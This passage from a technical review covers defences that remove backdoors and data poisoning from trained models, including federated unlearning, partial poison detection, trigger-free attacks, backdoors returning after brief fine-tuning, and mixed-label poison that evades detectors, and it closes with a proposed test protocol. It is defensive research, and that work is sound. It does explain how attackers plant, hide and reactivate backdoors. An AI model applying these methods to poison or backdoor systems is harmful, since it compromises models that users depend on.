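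Wang and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST against FedRecover, which rebuilds the model from stored updates and asks clients for new ones in certain rounds. The server removed 20 malicious clients out of 100, and a fifth of the remaining 80 then attacked the recovery. When the server averaged the updates in the ordinary way, the rebuilt model had an ASR of 98%, compared with 0% when nobody attacked the recovery. Its error rate on clean digits was 4%, so the recovery would have looked successful in an accuracy test.

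The results depended heavily on how the server combined the clients' updates. When it used the median or a trimmed average, which leaves out extreme values, the backdoor's ASR stayed at 2% to 3%. These rules gave less protection when the original attackers had tried to make the model generally inaccurate. FedRecover's error rate under BadUnlearn was then 39% with the median and 23% with the trimmed average.

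The proposed defence, UnlearnGuard, relies more on the server's records. It estimates what each remaining client would send and accepts the estimate if it is consistent with that client's recent updates from the first stage. Otherwise, it asks the client for a new update. In the backdoor test, the version that checks distance reduced the ASR from 98% to 1%, and the version meant to check direction reduced it to 0%. But the published formula for the direction check sets a maximum similarity and no minimum, so it would accept an estimate pointing the opposite way. The stored records took up as much as 200 GB, even for this simple task.

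Wang and colleagues attacked methods that rebuild or correct the model, not methods that train it to diverge from a frozen reference. But in Karimian and colleagues' procedure, clients send new updates in every phase, and each client already has the poisoned model that a BadUnlearn attacker would try to preserve. UnlearnGuard's check would be difficult to apply to the divergence steps, because the server would have no similar updates from ordinary training to compare them with.

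## When does the removal fail or come undone?

A defence can pass its first tests and still leave a model that an attacker can exploit. Image models repaired by methods other than divergence losses have regained their backdoors after further training on as few as one to ten poisoned images. Divergence losses can work even when the detector misses much of the poison, but they are poorly suited to attacks without a trigger.

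### When the detector misses some of the poison

*Corrective Machine Unlearning*, by Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, examines what happens when a developer finds only part of the poisoned data. In the CIFAR-10 test, they put a small white patch on 500 of the 50,000 training images and labelled all 500 as class zero. They gave each removal method between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images, in 10-point steps, and measured how accurately the model classified new images with the patch after removal.

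Deleting the known poison and retraining from scratch brought no improvement when the developer had found less than 80% of the poison. Finding 80% was still not enough to remove the backdoor, even though only 100 poisoned images, or 0.2% of the training data, remained. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also argues that retraining is not a gold standard if unknown poison stays in the data.

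Goel and colleagues also tested SCRUB, which trains the main model to diverge from a frozen copy of the compromised model. SCRUB did poorly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when much of the poison was still unknown. But it did well on PCam, a set of tissue scans with two classes, even when the developer had found little of the poison. They had expected this because, with two classes, moving away from the wrong answer leads to the right one.

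Missed poison can't fully explain SCRUB's failure. SCRUB's preservation steps train on everything outside the forget set, including missed poison with false labels, and they did so on PCam too. The CIFAR-100 and PCam tests also used the same type of network, so the number of classes is a likely reason for the different results.

Anti-Backdoor Learning and DUP both greatly lowered the attack success rate (ASR) in tests where they had flagged only part of the poison. However, those tests measured how often the attacker's answer disappeared, while Goel and colleagues measured how often the right answer returned. DUP also has an advantage over SCRUB because its preservation loss uses a separate set of trusted examples, so it never trains on missed poison.

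Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) was the most successful method on the image backdoors when little of the poison was known. It estimates how important each weight is for the known poison compared with the remaining data, then shrinks the weights with the highest ratios. SSD restored accuracy on triggered images with only 10% of the poison identified, but clean accuracy dropped by an average of 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100. *Potion* (2024) addresses the same problem and reports an average accuracy loss of 1.41% for its method, compared with 5.68% for SSD.

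A developer can also use the model's mistakes to find more of the poisoned training data. *Delta-Influence* (2024) starts from as little as one test example that the attack affects. It traces the mistake back to the training data using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction. The developer then retrains without the examples the method identifies.

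Goel and colleagues drew the known poisoned images at random, with no clean images mixed in. A real detector is more likely to miss the poisoned images that look most normal, so the ones it finds may not represent the rest. Training with a divergence loss could then remove the model's response to an obvious form of the trigger but not to a fainter one.

### Attacks without a trigger

Identifying all the poisoned data doesn't guarantee that the removal will work. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning methods on a CIFAR-10 model with all the poisoned data identified and found that the results varied considerably with the type of attack and its settings.

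Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave eight unlearning methods every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. One of their attacks planted a trigger word in a language model. The other three had no trigger:

- A targeted attack makes the model misclassify particular test images. The measure is how often it does so.
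- An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's accuracy in general, so the measure is ordinary test accuracy.
- A Gaussian attack adds random noise to training examples. It hardly changes the model's behaviour but leaves a trace that a tester can look for.

To find that trace in an image model, the tester calculates

$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi \rangle}{\epsilon\,\|g\|}$$

for each poisoned image. Here $\xi$ is the added noise, $\epsilon$ is its standard deviation, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the original image. For a model that never trained on the noise, the average of $I$ is close to zero. If the average is still clearly positive after unlearning, the poisoned images continue to influence the model.

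None of the eight methods removed every type of poison. SCRUB failed against the targeted attack on images but partly removed the Gaussian poison from a text classifier. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after the indiscriminate attack and 10 epochs of unlearning. Retraining without the poison gave 89.2% accuracy.

| Poisoned images | Before unlearning | Training on the remaining data | SCRUB |
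|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 750 | 81.7% | 87.7% | 85.5% |
| 1,000 | 77.2% | 87.6% | 85.5% |
| 1,250 | 69.6% | 86.7% | 84.2% |

SCRUB recovered much of the accuracy lost to this attack, according to Pawelczyk and colleagues' own figures, although they write that it "completely fails" against it. But ordinary training on the remaining data did better over the same number of epochs, so the divergence steps appear to have added nothing.

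Removal may fail when the attack doesn't change the reference model's answers on the poisoned training images. Suppose an attacker wants the model to label one photograph of a dog as a frog, and slightly alters 750 training images without changing their labels. The reference model mislabels the dog photograph, which isn't in the training data, but it probably classifies the 750 altered images correctly. If the defender flags those images and trains the main model to disagree with the reference model on them, the main model moves away from correct answers, and nothing directly corrects its answer for the dog.

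The indiscriminate attack is spread even more widely. The attacker chooses a bad set of weights $\theta$ and alters images so that

$$\sum_{\text{clean}} \nabla_\theta\,\ell + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} \nabla_\theta\,\ell \approx 0.$$

At these weights, the gradients from the poisoned images cancel those from the clean images, which would otherwise improve the model, so training can settle there. The cancellation depends on the sum over the whole dataset, so no single image has to show unusual behaviour. The poisoned images also share no pattern that a detector could find or a reference model could learn early.

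Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison moves a model's weights further than clean data does, and in a direction that training on clean data doesn't reverse. Their experiments with linear and logistic regression support both ideas. If the same holds for large networks, a defence needs information from the poison itself, which favours using a flagged set. But the results in the table don't fit this explanation well, because training on the remaining data alone recovered most of the lost accuracy.

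For attacks like these, the best response is to delete the poisoned data and retrain, if the developer can find nearly all of it. *Delta-Influence* suits this search because it starts from a misclassified example and doesn't need a trigger.

### How little training brings a backdoor back

Developers often train a finished model further for a new purpose. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, by Min, Qin and colleagues, tests whether such training can restore a backdoor that a defence seems to have removed. They trained repaired CIFAR-10 models for five epochs on 1,000 images, one to ten of them poisoned. The original attack had poisoned 5% of the training data.

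The table gives the ASR before and after this extra training, with the number of poisoned images in brackets. SSBA is an attack whose faint trigger differs from image to image.

| Model | BadNets (5) | Blend (1) | SSBA (10) | Clean-label (2) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Never poisoned | 0.6 → 0.2% | 0.9 → 8.1% | 0.6 → 1.3% | 0.8 → 1.3% |
| ANP (prunes the network) | 4.2 → 100% | 0.3 → 54.9% | 0.4 → 82.7% | 0.9 → 97.9% |
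| FST (fine-tunes it) | 0.8 → 100% | 0.8 → 99.9% | 0.6 → 85.5% | 0.4 → 90.4% |
| BTI (reconstructs the trigger) | 1.1 → 100% | 0.0 → 99.8% | 2.5 → 68.6% | 2.6 → 100% |
| Exact purification | 0.9 → 1.1% | 3.4 → 4.9% | 0.5 → 2.5% | 0.5 → 0.4% |
| PAM | 1.1 → 3.9% | 1.7 → 2.7% | 1.2 → 3.3% | 4.9 → 8.3% |

ANP, FST and BTI all reduced the attack success rate (ASR) below 5%, but the backdoor returned far more easily than a never-poisoned model could learn it. Exact purification, which fine-tunes the model on triggered images with their correct labels, almost completely prevented this return. It assumes that the defender knows the trigger, so Min and colleagues use it as an ideal for comparison.

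Min and colleagues also blended the weights of each repaired model with those of the backdoored one. After exact purification, the attack stayed weak until the backdoored model made up more than 80% of the blend. With the other repaired models, the attack success rate rose above 20% at a smaller share of the backdoored model. They conclude that most repairs leave the model too close to the backdoored one.

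PAM, their own defence, tries to move the model further away. It uses triggers reconstructed by BTI and calculates each training gradient at

$$W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\|W_0 - W\|},$$

where $W$ is the current model, $W_0$ is the backdoored one and $\rho$ is the size of the step between them. The attack is stronger at this point, so the gradient continues to correct it after it has become weak in $W$ itself. PAM then applies the gradient to $W$. Clean accuracy fell by about two percentage points on CIFAR-10. PAM was weaker on Tiny-ImageNet, where the ASR for SSBA rose from 4.5% to 14.3% after the extra training.

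None of the defences in this comparison trains a model to diverge from an attack reference, so the comparison doesn't measure how quickly a backdoor would return after DUP or BeDKD. However, two models' outputs can differ greatly even when their weights are close. Anyone who removes DUP's adapter gets the backdoored model back, and gradually reducing the adapter's strength follows the same kind of path that Min and colleagues studied. A developer can merge the adapter into the weights before release, but would still need to test how easily the backdoor returns.

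An attacker may be able to reactivate the backdoor without retraining the deployed model. Min and colleagues trained a small network to make slight changes to triggered images that imitate the effect of relearning. These changes raised the ASR of the repaired models by an average of 66 percentage points. Building the network requires a retrained copy of a repaired model, but the changes also worked to some extent on models repaired with other defences, where the ASR averaged 32%. In federated learning, attackers can restore the backdoor during the recovery itself, as in BadUnlearn.

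The success of exact purification suggests that the defender could also fine-tune the model on correct labels for the flagged inputs, if there are few enough for people to label. Clean inputs flagged by mistake would do no harm, because their labels would also be correct. This would not match exact purification if the detector had missed important forms of the trigger, but it could make the divergence loss unnecessary.

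### Poison that resembles clean data

An attacker can make poisoned inputs harder to separate from clean ones by using a fainter trigger, poisoning fewer examples or leaving some labels correct. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) explains why subtle backdoors are hard to find. It studies detectors that decide whether a finished model contains a backdoor, not which inputs are poisoned, but the underlying problem is similar.

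Many of these detectors search, for each class, for an input that gives that class an unusually high score. The target class gets part of its score from the trigger and part from its ordinary features. If the trigger contributes little, another class with very distinctive features may score just as high.

Yang and colleagues therefore search only directions orthogonal to a class's ordinary features. In a simple linear model, the maximum score then falls to zero for every class except the target, whose score is $\|b_\perp\|$, the length of the part of the trigger's contribution that the target class's ordinary features can't account for. The approach weakens as an attacker makes the trigger's features more like those of the target class, because $\|b_\perp\|$ approaches zero and the signal disappears.

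A mixed-label attack can also evade the attack-trained reference model. In the news classifier, the attacker could add the trigger to both sport and business articles but relabel only the sport articles as world news. To learn the attack, a model then has to recognise both the trigger and the topic, which probably takes longer than learning the trigger alone. A reference model that stops training early may therefore miss the attack.

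A frozen copy would contain the backdoor, but it would classify the triggered business articles correctly. If the detector flagged them, the divergence loss would push the main model away from the correct label.

This attack can also mislead a tester who averages the ASR over topics. If only sport articles activate the backdoor, a perfect attack has an average ASR of 33% over the three topics other than world news. The tester needs to report the ASR separately for each original class.

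Better detectors can make evasion harder. Yang and colleagues report promising results against an attacker who knows their method, and DUP still removed most of the backdoor when attackers tried to hide triggered inputs from its detector. But there may be no general solution. Goel and colleagues cite learning theory results suggesting that a small sample of known poison may not be enough to find the rest if the changes are subtle and the data have many dimensions. They had at most 500 identified images, and each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values.

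### What published evaluations leave out

Many papers don't test for these failures. In the review by Abad and colleagues, only about 58% of defences were tested against an attacker who knows the defence. About 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used the much larger ImageNet-1K. Around 5% reported running time. Most papers didn't discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor.

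Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments using each defence's default settings. CBD, which is related to the divergence technique and uses early stopping, had an average ASR between 13% and 46% on CIFAR-100, depending on how much of the data was poisoned. When none of the data was poisoned, its average clean accuracy was only 44%. The default settings may have put some defences at a disadvantage, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tune the settings to it.

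Results can also vary between identical runs. When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets test ten times, the attack success rate (ASR) fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences. Their guidelines recommend repeating runs, varying models and datasets, reporting running times, and testing both with adaptive attackers and with no attack. The guidelines don't cover recovered accuracy or relearning, both of which matter for this technique.

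### A test protocol for divergence-based removal

For a test to be useful, researchers should state whether the attack reference is newly trained, stopped early or frozen, and should use the same data and computing budget for each version where possible. The numbers below are suggestions.

1. **Choose tasks with different numbers of classes.** Include one two-class task and at least two larger ones, such as AG's News and CIFAR-100. Test a fixed trigger, a faint or stylistic one, a clean-label attack and a mixed-label attack. Poison 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10% of the data. Add a targeted attack without a trigger to see whether the defence makes matters worse.

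2. **Vary the detector's errors.** Use a simulated detector that misses 0%, 10%, 50% or 90% of the poison and wrongly flags 0%, 1% or 6% of clean inputs. Select the missed examples at random in one set of runs, and choose the ones that look most like clean data in another. Then repeat the test with the real detector.

3. **Include simple alternatives.** Compare the defended model with an undefended one and with one that was never poisoned. Retrain another from scratch without the flagged data. If this gives equally good results, the only advantage of the divergence loss is a saving in time or data. Also fine-tune all the weights on the same clean data, once without the divergence loss and once with correct labels for the flagged inputs.

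4. **Tune the defence without using the true trigger.** Goel and colleagues chose settings by averaging accuracy on a validation set with the share of known poison whose predicted class changed. A defender can calculate this score, but it also rewards a change to another wrong class. Report how the chosen settings compare with the best ones found afterwards.

5. **Count every answer to triggered inputs.** Use inputs that played no part in the removal. For each original class, report the share that the model assigns to the target class, the true class and any other class. Include triggered inputs that already belong to the target class, because they can reveal a reversed backdoor. Report clean accuracy by class as well.

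6. **Let the attacker adapt.** Test an attacker who makes the poison resemble clean data and knows how the defender obtains the reference. Report the detector's errors and the final ASR, so that readers can see which part of the defence failed.

7. **Repeat each test at least five times.** Report the average, the spread and the running time.

8. **Try to restore the backdoor.** Train each defended model for five epochs on 1,000 images or texts, with 1, 2, 5 and then 10 poisoned examples among them. Do the same with the never-poisoned model for comparison, and disregard any amount that teaches it the backdoor too. If the defence uses an adapter, merge it into the weights first.
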